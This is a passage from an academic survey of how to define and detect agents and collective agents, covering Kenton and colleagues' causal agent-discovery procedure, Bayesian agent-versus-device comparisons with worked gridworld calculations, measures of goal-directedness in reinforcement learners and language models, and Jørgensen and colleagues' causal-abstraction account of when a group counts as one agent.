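The procedure will find a decision if the model includes something the agent is trying to affect, if that thing matters enough to shape the agent's behaviour, and if the experimenter can make lasting changes to which the best response differs and the agent can respond. Under these conditions alone it may also produce false positives. Kenton and colleagues proved that it gives exactly the right answer under five stronger assumptions:

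1. Each agent's decisions and utilities are connected with one another and unconnected with those of other agents, and every decision can affect something its agent values.
2. After any set of lasting changes, every agent plays a best response in every situation it might face.
3. When several policies are equally good, an agent always picks the same one.
4. Only decisions have terminal edges running into their mechanisms.
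5. The experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way at all.

The third assumption is needed when the keeper gives the mouse cheese wherever it goes. Both directions are then equally good, so the mouse might switch from right to left just as the experimenter changes the ice. The mouse would seem to care which square it was on, and its position could be mistaken for a utility. In the trapdoor experiment, a switch at the wrong moment could instead hide a real decision.

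Without the fourth assumption, anything whose mechanism adapts in this pattern will appear as a decision, whether or not an agent is present. The theorem therefore cannot show that whatever adapts in this way is an agent, because it already assumes so. It does establish that if a system consists of ideal players and ordinary mechanisms, the experiments will reveal which is which.

Kenton and colleagues regard their first assumption as troublesome and the others as more benign. For groups, the second and fifth are also demanding. A trade union or a parliament seldom finds the best response to a new situation, let alone to every situation it might face. Nor can anybody make the members' rules depend on their circumstances in every conceivable way. In the discussion of the paper, Leventov argued that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can intervene on it and it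 shows only through the variable it governs. Everitt thought the experiment was valuable mainly because it could be run in principle, which keeps people's thinking grounded even when they can't run it. That defends the definition but leaves open how much a partial experiment on a real group can show.

### Where the procedure miscounts

The paper includes two cases that break the first assumption. In one, a robot helps a human whose preferences it can learn only by watching the human. They have the same goal, so the model has one shared utility, with terminal edges running from it to all their decisions. The procedure counts them as one agent. Kenton and colleagues call this result incorrect and suggest that a future version might separate the two by examining how their policies depend on each other.

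In the other case, the procedure misses an agent. Suppose a host puts biscuits at one end of a table and cares only about where the guest sits. The guest wants to be near the biscuits but must choose a seat before seeing them, so the guest relies on where the host usually puts them. The host's habit therefore affects where the guest sits, but the host can't change today's seat by moving today's biscuits. The procedure detects only agents who value something that their individual choices affect, so the host's choice appears as a chance variable.

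The shared-utility error matters most for collective agency, because it makes groups look more unified than they are. Suppose an experimenter in the office with orchids models the ten windows as ten decisions and includes one variable for the temperature of the corner. All ten policies respond to that variable, so the procedure finds one agent. It would find one agent even if the workers had never discussed the matter and each privately loved orchids. In the other office, the result depends on what the experimenter measures. If each worker has a separate variable for how warm they feel, the procedure finds ten agents. If there is a single variable for the temperature of the room, it finds one agent, even though each worker is acting to cool themselves.

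Kenton and colleagues' rule can treat two opponents as one agent. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) give an example in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, in which one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and the other wants as few. If the model has only one variable for the number of bicycles, both policies respond to it for its own sake, so the rule assigns them to the same agent. Giving each agent a separate utility variable does not help, because the two variables would be linked logically rather than causally. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore took utilities out of the graph and defined them as functions that assign a score to each outcome, so that two agents can score the same variable in opposite ways.

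### Choosing the variables

A variable can be a decision in one model and not in another. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with three variables: the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. If a model includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are its goal, because the designer would have drawn a different blueprint if temperature had been measured on another scale. If the model omits the blueprint, the thermometer appears as a decision, since a different scale would have led to a different thermometer. If it omits only the readings, the blueprint is a decision whose goal is to produce a certain kind of thermometer.

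Kenton and colleagues consider none of these answers unreasonable, because somebody did decide what kind of thermometer to make. But a reader who saw only the model without the blueprint could easily conclude that the thermometer was an agent. When a decision is missing from a model, its direct effects take its place, as do the direct causes of a missing utility.

The paper advises choosing variables that the experimenter knows how to measure and change, including their mechanisms. The possible values of a variable should cover every outcome without overlapping, and no value of one variable should logically rule out a value of another. This advice does not settle how finely to divide a system. Kenton wrote in the online discussion that he expected a coarser choice of variables to preserve the presence of agency, though he had no results on this. He wrote that it would not preserve the number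 of agents, which is what is in dispute for collective agency. In the paper's example, the two components of a learning system can also be modelled as one agent.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that agency is relative to a frame, which here means the experimenter's choice of system boundary, variables, timescale and permitted interventions. The argument is meant to hold however the debates about defining agency turn out. Anyone who reports that a group passed a test should therefore also report the frame, especially whether it included the members as separate variables.

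### Rocks, thermostats and trained policies

The rock that blocks a pipe fails the test because nothing about it adapts. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that in their framework every variable perfectly maximizes a utility function that gives all outcomes the same score. That includes the rock. They therefore distinguish non-trivial agents, which must also behave differently under at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This requirement excludes the rock, but taken literally it does not exclude the formula for predicting clicks, which changes when people do and also maximizes a constant score. Kenton and colleagues' check does exclude the formula, because it requires the response to disappear when the choice has no effects.

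Thermostats and trained programs are harder to classify. An installed thermostat fails the test when somebody alters the heater, but it passes if the system includes the designers who built it. The same is true of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape a program's behaviour. Suppose a program has finished learning to play a video game. If somebody then swaps the left and right controls, the program will keep moving the wrong way, though it would have learned the opposite moves if the controls had been swapped before training. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the trained program, or policy, that it produces.

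The two verdicts come from experiments that begin at different times. The policy can adapt to a change made before design or training begins, but not to one made afterwards. Deciding whether the creation process belongs to the system therefore amounts to deciding when the experimenter may intervene. Even the rock would pass the test if a plumber had chosen it to fit the pipe and the experimenter had changed the pipe's width before the plumber chose.

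Leventov thought many readers would find it strange to apply the word "agent" to a system together with the process that created it, since they think of agents as physical objects. Ryan Carey, commenting on the summary by Kenton and colleagues, asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from representing a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Everitt replied that the reflex and the ant's fighting would be different if the species had evolved in a different world, so their agency comes from evolution, much as the thermostat's comes from its designers. He suggested reserving the term "proper agents" for systems such as humans, who can adapt without evolving again.

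For a group, including the creation process can change who the agent is. Suppose a bank's customers form an orderly queue between ropes. If the ropes slowed everyone down, the manager would move them. The queue and the manager together would then adapt, but this would be evidence about the manager. To test the customers as a group, we would have to leave the ropes in place and see whether the customers found a new arrangement themselves.

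A report on such cases can give the timescale on which the system adapts instead of a yes or no. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues contrast a person who puts on a coat in the cold with a species that evolves warmer fur over many generations. They propose measuring how quickly a system adapts by varying how long an intervention lasts, and how well it adapts by comparing its performance with and without the intervention. The installed thermostat does not adapt to the altered heater within a winter, but a line of thermostats might adapt over several years of redesign.

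### Language models that adapt within a conversation

A language model's parameters, the numbers set by training, generally stay the same while people use it, like those of the trained game-playing program. But its behavior later in a conversation depends on what happened earlier, so it may respond to new consequences without retraining. MacDermott and colleagues borrowed a scale from Dennett that ranks creatures by how they adapt: by evolution, by experience, by planning or by learning from others. They thought language models probably belong on the highest level, because people can teach them some things in the prompt and they learn much from humans during training.

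Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, made adaptation one of three conditions for what they call functional agency, along with generating actions towards an objective and representing how actions relate to outcomes. All three come in degrees. A thermostat does not adapt, while a language model has contextual adaptation, using the conversation so far without changing its parameters. Some robotic grippers also update their policy's parameters, for instance when one of the grippers becomes less responsive. Miehling and colleagues were more sceptical about language models' grasp of outcomes, which they described as correlations between prompts and responses.

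Whether a model that adapts within a conversation satisfies Kenton and colleagues' definition depends on what counts as its policy. If the policy is the complete rule that turns any conversation into a reply, it stays fixed, and the model fails for the same reason as the game-playing program. If each exchange is a round and the policy is how the model acts in that round, the policy can change between rounds. There is a good argument for allowing this second description. The program with the levers does not need to rewrite its own code either. Its record of past payouts is enough to change which lever it picks, and Kenton and colleagues treat that as a policy responding to its consequences. A human could also be described as following a single fixed rule that turns a lifetime of experience into the next action.

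A language model can therefore count as an agent within a conversation, even if its training process is excluded, but only if it is shown to adapt. An experimenter could give a model two commands for moving a file and secretly swap what they do. The model should learn from the results to use the other command. Telling it to switch commands would be a weaker test, since it might only be following an instruction. The experimenter should also check that the model stops responding to the swap when both commands have the same effect. In a new conversation with no record of the old one, the model will presumably go back to the original command, so the agent may last no longer than the conversation.

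### How much the experiments reveal about the inside

Two papers question whether tests of this kind rely on the right evidence. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that inferring agency only from outward behaviour is circular. Behaviour then becomes the mark of agency, although it can be misleading about what is happening internally. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) lists Kenton and colleagues among researchers who model agents from outside, and contrasts predicting data by the intentional stance with discovering causal mechanisms.

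The second criticism is only partly fair to Kenton and colleagues. Their experimenter does intervene, so an arrow from the cheese to the mouse's policy is a causal finding. But the arrow shows only what the policy responds to, not what inside the mouse produces the response. The Causal Incentives Working Group, which includes several of the paper's authors, has results that connect robust behaviour with an internal causal model, although Kenton and colleagues' procedure does not look for such a model.

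With a group, the experimenter can often examine the members' roles by adding variables to the model. Suppose the workers in the office with orchids open and close the windows on the orders of one manager who loves the plants. In a model that includes only the windows and the temperature of the corner, the windows appear as decisions. If the experimenter adds the manager's orders, the terminal edge runs into the orders instead. The workers would follow the orders no matter how the windows affected the orchids, so their own rules do not adapt. In this larger model, the agent is the manager rather than the office.

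## Weighing an agent description against a device description

In Kenton and colleagues' test, an experimenter changes how the world works and observes how the system responds. An earlier approach needs only a record of what the system did. The observer tries to predict that record by assuming the system has a goal, then by assuming it follows a fixed rule, and checks which assumption works better. The result is a probability instead of a yes or no.

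Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison between agent and device descriptions into a calculation. A device description predicts a system's behavior from a mapping of inputs to outputs. An agent description predicts it from a goal and the assumption that the system pursues that goal well. Newton's laws describe a falling stone better than a desire to reach the ground, which doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. An agent description works better for the network that picked moves for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. A mechanical description would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple.

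### Averaging over rules and goals

The observer does not know which rule a device would follow or which goal an agent would have, so Orseau and colleagues average over many of each. The observer lists possible rules and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Each rule makes the recorded outputs more or less probable, given the recorded inputs, and *D* is the weighted average of these probabilities. *G* is the same kind of average over possible goals. If the observer starts out thinking that agents and devices are equally likely, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives

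P(agent) = *G* / (*G* + *D*).

To find *G*, the observer works out the best action for each goal at every step. The agent takes a best action with probability 1 − *ε* and otherwise picks one of the others at random. Since nobody knows the error rate *ε*, the observer treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely and averages over them. Suppose there are *n* possible actions, only one is best at each step, and the system took it on *k* of *T* steps. The probability of the record under that goal is then

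1/(*T* + 1) × 1/C(*T*, *k*) × 1/(*n* − 1)^(*T* − *k*),

where C(*T*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* steps out of *T*. If the system never made a mistake, only the first factor remains.

A device reacts to its context, such as what is in front of it and what it did last. Within each context, the observer treats every possible set of probabilities for the *n* actions as equally likely. If a context came up *t* times and the system took the various actions *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ times, that context contributes

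(*n* − 1)! × *t*₁! × *t*₂! × … × *t*ₙ! / (*t* + *n* − 1)!

and *D* is the product of these numbers over all contexts. A device description therefore does best when the system always does the same thing in each context and there are few contexts.

### Twenty steps along a corridor

In a constructed example, an object can move up, down, left or right, and there are four balloons it might want to reach. It moves up a straight corridor for 20 steps towards the red balloon, with the other three behind it. At every step, moving up is the only best action for reaching the red balloon, so the red-balloon goal gives the record a probability of 1/21. With a weight of a quarter, this goal contributes 1/84 to *G*, and the other goals contribute almost nothing. The device description needs only one context (the way ahead is clear and the last move was up), so *D* is 3! × 20!/23!, or 1/1771. The probability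 that the object is an agent is 1771/(1771 + 84), or about 0.95.

This is surprisingly high for an object that only went straight ahead, as a ball on a smooth floor might. It is high because the agent description has one unknown error rate, while the device description has unknown probabilities for all four actions. If the observer instead supposed that the device follows one of four rules ("always go up", "always go down" and so on) with a single unknown error rate, *D* would also be 1/84, and the probability of agency would fall to 0.5.

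If the corridor is a staircase instead, the object has to alternate between up and right. Each step still has only one best action, so *G* is the same. But the device description needs two contexts, one for each previous move, and each occurs ten times. Each context contributes 1/286, so *D* is 1/81,796 and the probability of agency is about 0.999.

Mistakes have a much larger effect. Suppose that in the straight corridor, the red balloon is down a side passage after ten steps, but the object goes past the passage and continues up for another ten, so half of its steps are wrong. *G* falls to about 10⁻¹² because the agent description has to specify which steps were wrong and which wrong action the object took each time. *D* stays at 1/1771, and the probability of agency drops to about two in a billion.

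### Six paths through a gridworld

Orseau and colleagues tested the method by steering a triangle through a small maze containing four coloured balloons. In the device description, the context was the kind of square in front of the triangle and the triangle's last move, which allows 24 contexts and more than 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each description assigned to the triangle's path, so a lower number is better and a difference of 2.3 is a factor of ten in probability.

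| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Towards one balloon, then to the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The method's results match common sense on the first three paths. The method also tolerates some incompetence. The triangle took nearly twice as long as necessary to reach the blue balloon, but the agent description was still favored by about 100,000 to one. Orseau and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of reaching that balloon at all.

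The method has no option for "neither", so the 0.92 probability of a device on the random path does not show that the device description was good. Guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would have scored 138.6, better than either description.

On the path with a change of goal, an agent description that allowed only one goal scored 92.14, and the odds were about a trillion to one in favour of a device. Orseau and colleagues then added the hypothesis that the agent could change its goal at step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1), so that changes become rarer over time. The score fell to 30.30, and the odds became about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent. The observer could also track the likely goal at each step, and became certain of the green balloon only after the triangle entered the corridor leading to it.

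### The missing hypothesis of several agents

One extra hypothesis about goals therefore reversed the verdict. The verdict also depends on which devices are considered. Orseau and colleagues considered including every rule a computer could follow, with a weight of 2^(−*l*) for a rule whose program is *l* bits long. But some of those programs contain a planner and a goal, so any agent could also count as a device, with a fixed number of extra bits for the planner. Penalizing computing time makes this harder, but the agent description isn't penalized for its planning, so everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggested penalizing complicated goals more heavily to compensate.

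A more serious omission for groups is the lack of a hypothesis that several agents produced the record. Every record has to come from one agent or one device. Orseau and colleagues did not need such a hypothesis because they assumed a single, clearly identified system. The following extension to a group is a constructed example and not part of their work.

Ten people leave a stadium, each down a separate aisle. Each can move in four directions, so the group has 4¹⁰ (about a million) possible joint actions at each step. They might be going to any of four places. At each of 20 steps, only one joint action is best for reaching the street, and the group takes it every time, with each person walking straight ahead.

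| Description | Probability of the record |
|---|---|
| One collective with one goal | 1/84 |
| Ten agents with separately chosen goals | 6 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Ten devices, each with its own rule | 3 × 10⁻³³ |
| Ten devices with the same rule | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Ten agents with the same goal, each with its own error rate | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Ten agents with the same goal and the same error rate | 1/804 |

An observer who considered only the first three descriptions would be almost certain that the crowd was a collective agent. But ten separately chosen goals poorly describe people who all want to go home, and ten unrelated rules poorly describe a self-organizing pattern, whose members typically follow much the same rule. Giving all the devices one rule raises their score by a factor of more than 10²⁶, though it remains far below the collective's.

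Describing the group as ten agents with the same goal and the same error rate brings the score much closer to that of the collective description. The remaining gap, a factor of about ten, is due only to how the observer handled uncertainty about mistakes. If the observer starts out equally unsure how often all ten people get a step right and how often the collective does, both descriptions score exactly 1/84, and the record gives no reason to prefer one collective to ten people who want the same thing.

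Mistakes could break the tie, but the result could be misleading. Suppose one person goes left at one step instead of straight on. Orseau and colleagues' formula assumes that an agent that makes a mistake is equally likely to take any of the wrong actions. A collective agent has about a million wrong joint actions, most of which send several people the wrong way. Describing the group as ten agents with the same goal and error rate therefore predicts the single mistake about 3,700 times better. But members of a real team also make mistakes one at a time, so this doesn't show that there is no team, only that the formula models a team's mistakes badly.

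An observer can make almost any orderly crowd look like a collective agent by leaving out the hypothesis that its members each have the same goal for their own reasons. This is a mathematical form of the objection that interpretivism attributes agency too easily.

Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, supply some of the missing hypotheses. Their algorithm infers from several agents' actions which of them are cooperating. An agent may plan for its own reward, treating the others as a predictable part of its surroundings, or it may do its part in a joint plan that maximizes the team's total reward. In their experiments, three hunters moved around a grid with two stags and two hares. A hunter could catch a hare alone for one point, but at least two hunters had to enter a stag's square together to catch it and share 20 points. The algorithm's inferences about who was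 working with whom closely matched the judgments of 37 human participants.

In a stag hunt, a hunter's choice to ignore a nearby hare and help corner a stag is evidence of a joint plan. However, Shum and colleagues assume that every hunter is an agent, and their "team-agent" is something each member imagines while planning. Their method can therefore detect teamwork, but it does not test whether the team has a goal of its own.

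### Adding interventions to the record

Kenton and colleagues criticize the comparison for two reasons. If a system has only a few possible behaviours, the shortest description of what it does is already very short, so assuming it has a goal cannot shorten it. The comparison also uses only the system's actual behaviour, so it may classify a rock that fits a pipe as an agent that wants to block the pipe.

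The mouse on the ice illustrates the first problem. It has only two actions and goes right every day. If cheese is the only goal under consideration and the device has only one context, the agent and device descriptions both assign a probability of 1/(*T* + 1) to *T* such days, so the probability of agency stays at 0.5 however long the observer watches.

The observer can also use a record in which an experimenter has changed the world. Suppose the cheese is usually on the right for 20 days and then usually on the left for 20, not counting the days when the mouse is learning about the change. If the mouse always takes the better direction, the agent description scores 1/41. A device description with a separate rule for each position of the cheese scores 1/21 × 1/21, so the probability of agency rises to about 0.91. If the experimenter also reverses the ice, there are four combinations of ice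 and cheese. With 20 days of each, the agent description scores 1/81, the device description with four rules scores 1/194,481, and the probability of agency is about 0.9996.

Interventions largely answer the first criticism, because a single goal predicts what the mouse will do in each new situation, while a device description needs another rule for each one. They also help with the second, because the record would include the rock doing nothing after somebody widened the pipe.

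In a real experiment, a group that takes weeks to notice a change will make many mistakes in the meantime, and the corridor example shows how quickly mistakes lower the agent description's score. The observer therefore has to either decide in advance how long to let the group learn or include the learning in the description.

Even when a system is clearly an agent, its behaviour may not reveal its goal. A mouse that moves to the right-hand square, where there is cheese, may want the cheese or may like that square. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts to infer the rewards an agent is seeking from its behaviour, but in any single environment, infinitely many sets of rewards may be consistent with the same behaviour. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) proved that an experimenter who can freely choose how actions lead from one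 state to another needs only a small number of experiments to identify the rewards as fully as possible.

Two ambiguities remain. First, multiplying all the rewards by a positive number or adding the same amount to each doesn't change behaviour, but this is only a change of units. Second, an agent that values everything equally could do anything, including what was observed. No experiment can logically rule this out, but Bayes' rule makes it improbable. An indifferent agent choosing among the four moves at random would have only about a 9 × 10⁻¹³ probability of taking the 20 steps up the straight corridor.

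Amin and Singh assume the experimenter knows that there is one agent and that it acts optimally. With a group, even finding the exact goal would not show whether it belongs to the collective or to its individual members. Ten agents who share a goal and manage to coordinate would respond to every change in the task just as a single collective with that goal would. To tell the two cases apart, the experimenter would have to change what individual members stand to gain while keeping the shared task the same.

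### Measuring goal-directedness against chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares the agent description with random choice instead of with a device. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better a system's decisions can be predicted by assuming it pursues a goal than by guessing at random.

The calculation has to allow for agents that are not very good at what they do. For each level of success a system could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues find the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. They choose whichever of these policies best predicts the system. The score is the average of

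log(probability the policy gives to the decision) − log(1/*n*),

added up over all the decisions, where *n* is the number of options. Consider a mouse that can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and so does a mouse that always runs away from it.

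The score is zero for random behaviour and for any goal the system cannot affect. It also depends on how hard the goal is to achieve by accident. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a grid where a program had to reach a goal region without going over a cliff. As they enlarged the region from one square to four, the score of the best policy fell from 37.8 to 18.9, though it was lowest, at 16.8, with three squares. When they instead searched for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The program always went to the nearest part of the region, so it behaved as if only that part were its goal. A crowd leaving by the nearest gate would similarly seem to be aiming for that gate in particular, until the gate was locked and the crowd left by another.

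The measure proposed by MacDermott and colleagues does not need the distinction between object-level and mechanism variables that Kenton and colleagues rely on. MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues' procedure can find an agent in one model of the mouse and none in another, although both models describe the same causal situation. But their own measure depends on which variables the observer chooses. Any system that never acts at random is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions if the observer allows complicated enough goals. The measure also applies only to the circumstances in which the observer has seen the system. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that applying it under interventions might help to separate real goals from ones that merely fit the observed behaviour, but they leave this to future work.

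For groups, chance is an even weaker alternative to test an agent description against than a device is. Ten mice that always go to visible cheese score 0.69 each. If the observer treats them as one system making ten decisions, the system scores 6.9, which is just the sum of the individual scores. A high group score therefore doesn't show whether the group has a collective goal or each member has its own.

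### Sampling policies and later measures

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of generating a policy. The first is to choose its actions at random. The second is to choose rewards at random and then find a policy that is nearly optimal for them. Their measure of goal-directedness is the probability of getting the policy in the second way divided by the probability of getting it in the first. A policy scores highly if it does well for many different rewards. They also consider sparse rewards, which are close to zero nearly everywhere, because a policy that is good at reaching a few valuable states probably has to look far ahead.

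Xu and Rivera cannot list every possible reward function, so they train a classifier to estimate the probability *p* that a policy was generated from rewards. The policy's score is *p*/(1 − *p*). In small random environments with ten states, the most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in place, because policies generated from rewards did so less often. In a simulated taxi game, the classifiers could tell the two kinds of training policy apart, but the tests on new policies were inconclusive. When Xu and Rivera randomly altered trained policies to stop them staying in place, the altered policies scored as more goal-directed than the originals. The classifier may therefore have learned to detect a side effect of pursuing rewards rather than the pursuit itself.

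Xu and Rivera also trained copies of a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, on either every word-piece in a text or only a few, then trained classifiers on the copies' internal activity. The classifiers could tell the copies apart on a second set of mathematics problems. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, cite this as an example of the problem of deciding what counts as a goal inside a model, because Xu and Rivera assume that training on only a few word-pieces corresponds to goal-directedness.

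Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, changed the question to how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal it has been given. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. If random choices give an average of 15 cm, full use of its abilities would give 18 cm, and it builds 17 cm, its score is 2/3. Everitt and colleagues find out what the model is able to do by testing it separately on parts of the task, such as measuring a block. Most of the models they tested in early 2025 scored below 1, often because the models took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. A weak model can still score 1, so the score is a better measure of effort than simple success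 is. But it assumes a particular goal, so it can't be used to find out whether a group has one.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) most directly combine goal measures with changed circumstances in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its performance. They also placed a key in grids with no door to unlock. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. An observer choosing between only two goals, the exit and the key, could therefore have found some evidence for both.

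Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so some of its mistakes may have come from errors in the map rather than from a different goal. In a group of models, each member would have its own map, and an observer would have to check whether the maps agreed before explaining the group's mistakes in the same way.

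## When several agents can be modelled as one

Describing ten people leaving a stadium as one collective can predict their movements exactly as well as describing them as ten people with the same goal. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen and colleagues use this kind of agreement to define a collective agent. They start with a detailed model in which the members are already agents with their own decisions and goals, and look for a simpler model in which a single rational agent replaces them. The group counts as a collective agent if the two models give the same predictions for what it does and for what it would do after a range of interventions.

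This definition does not require the members to share intentions or to think about one another's minds. Jørgensen and colleagues intend it to cover groups without a leader, such as an improvising jazz band, and groups whose members have different objectives, such as flowers and the insects that pollinate them.

### Two models with the same answers

A causal abstraction is a simpler causal model that yields the same results as a detailed one under matching interventions. The idea comes from outside the study of groups. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it takes for a brain or a neural network to carry out a particular computation. On their account, a researcher can intervene on the detailed system, let it run and translate the result into the simpler model's terms, or translate the intervention first and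 then run the simpler model. Both procedures must give the same result.

A committee of three neighbours, Ann, Bo and Cy, votes on whether to hire a snowplough. The road gets cleared if at least two vote yes. A detailed model contains the three votes and the road, while a simpler one contains only the committee's decision and the road.

Several mappings connect the detailed model to the simple one. A variable alignment assigns detailed variables to each simple variable, so here it assigns the three votes to the committee's decision. Each detailed variable can be assigned to at most one simple variable, and some may be left out. Value mappings translate the values of the detailed variables into values of the simple ones, so two or three yes votes become a "yes" from the committee. Intervention mappings translate what an experimenter does, so making Ann and Bo vote yes becomes making the committee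 decide yes. Making only Ann vote yes has no translation, because the decision still depends on the other two votes.

If the road ends up clear in the same circumstances in both models, the simpler model is an abstraction of the detailed one. But suppose the driver is Bo's cousin and comes only if Bo voted for him. Then the road stays snowed up if we make Ann and Cy vote yes and Bo vote no, but it gets cleared if we make Ann and Bo vote yes. Both interventions count as a "yes" from the committee, so the simpler model cannot match both results.

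For groups of agents, Jørgensen and colleagues apply the same idea to mechanisms, which include the agents' policies. They assume the policies settle into an equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is rational given everyone else's. By default, this means each policy is a best response to the others. The equilibria of the two models must produce the same probabilities for the outcomes, both without any intervention and under every intervention that has a translation.

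In a strong abstraction, an experimenter can also produce every setting of the simpler model's mechanisms by intervening on the detailed model. Without this requirement, the mappings might not translate any interventions, and the simpler model would then only have to match what the group does when no one intervenes.

The single agent in the simpler model must also be non-trivial, meaning that its policy differs under at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The same requirement excluded the rock in the pipe.

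### The actor and the critic

The clearest example is a common type of reinforcement learning program with two parts, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest estimate. The critic is scored only on accuracy, so it scores just as well for correctly predicting no reward as for correctly predicting a large one. The actor's score is the critic's estimate, whether or not any reward follows. The two parts together are good at getting reward, even though neither aims at it.

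Suppose the world has two states, and the program receives a reward 20% of the time in state 0 and 80% of the time in state 1. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.3, and action 1 with probability 0.9. An accurate critic estimates action 0 at 0.38 (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) and action 1 at 0.74 (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8), so the actor picks action 1. If an experimenter swaps the effects of the two actions, the critic's estimates swap too. The actor then picks action 0, and the program still gets the reward 74% of the time. But if the experimenter also holds the critic's estimates at their old values, the actor keeps picking action 1 and the program gets the reward only 38% of the time.

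Kenton and colleagues had already analysed this program. Their procedure for discovering agents finds two agents, because the critic responds to changes in what the actions do, while the actor responds only to the critic. This left a puzzle about incentives. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had questioned the use of diagrams to work out what a program is trying to influence. In a reasonable-looking diagram of this program, the critic is the only agent, which implies that the program isn't trying to influence the state or the reward, though intuitively it is trying to influence both.

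Kenton and colleagues showed that this diagram is wrong because the actor is an agent too. However, the available method for finding incentives worked only for single agents. They also drew a smaller diagram in which one agent chooses an action to get the reward, and this diagram gives the intuitive answer. They called it an accurate but less detailed description of the same system, but did not explain what justifies leaving out the critic.

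Jørgensen and colleagues supply that argument. Their mappings keep the action, the state and the reward as they are, and drop the critic's estimates and both parts' scores. Let *r*₀ and *r*₁ be the probabilities of reward in the two states, and *s*₀ and *s*₁ the probabilities that actions 0 and 1 lead to state 1. In the detailed model, the actor picks action 1 whenever the critic's estimate for it is at least as high as for action 0, which means that

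*r*₀(1 − *s*₁) + *r*₁*s*₁ ≥ *r*₀(1 − *s*₀) + *r*₁*s*₀.

A single agent that wants the reward would make the same comparison, so the two models agree for all values of the four probabilities. The abstraction is also strong, because every setting of the simpler model is a possible setting of the detailed one.

This result depends on which interventions the experimenter can make. Holding the critic's estimates fixed has no equivalent in the simpler model, which has no critic. An experimenter who can change only the world can therefore model the program as one agent, but an experimenter who can also intervene on the critic must model it as two.

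It also depends on the critic being right about actions that the actor never takes, even though errors about those actions don't affect the critic's score. After the swap, the critic might correctly estimate action 1 at 0.38 but wrongly estimate action 0 at 0.2. The actor would keep picking action 1, and the mistake would not lower the critic's score. Each part would be playing a best response, but together they would miss a reward they could get 74% of the time. Jørgensen and colleagues' model excludes this case by giving the critic correct estimates for both actions. In practice, such programs usually have to try other actions occasionally to learn what they are worth.

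### Why a shared goal is not enough

Two agents can also get stuck when they want exactly the same thing. In another of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, each of two agents chooses 0 or 1. Their shared payoff is 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they choose differently. Each agent's best response is to match the other's choice, so both choosing 0 and both choosing 1 are equilibria.

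A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 for each. The detailed model allows two outcomes but the simpler model allows only one, so the pair is not a collective agent. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues' procedure assigns decisions with a shared utility to the same agent.

An experiment could reveal the difference. Suppose the payoffs start the other way round, with 2 for both choosing 0, and the agents have settled on 0. The experimenter then swaps the payoffs. A single agent would switch both choices to 1. With two separate agents, one that switches alone reduces the payoff from 1 to nothing, so each has a reason to keep choosing 0.

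The experimenter has to choose the payoffs carefully, though. If the payoff is one point for each agent that chooses 1, then 1 is the best choice whatever the other agent does, and the pair acts just like a single agent. Ten workers who each privately love orchids would pass this kind of test, as long as each open window heats the corner by an amount that doesn't depend on the other windows.

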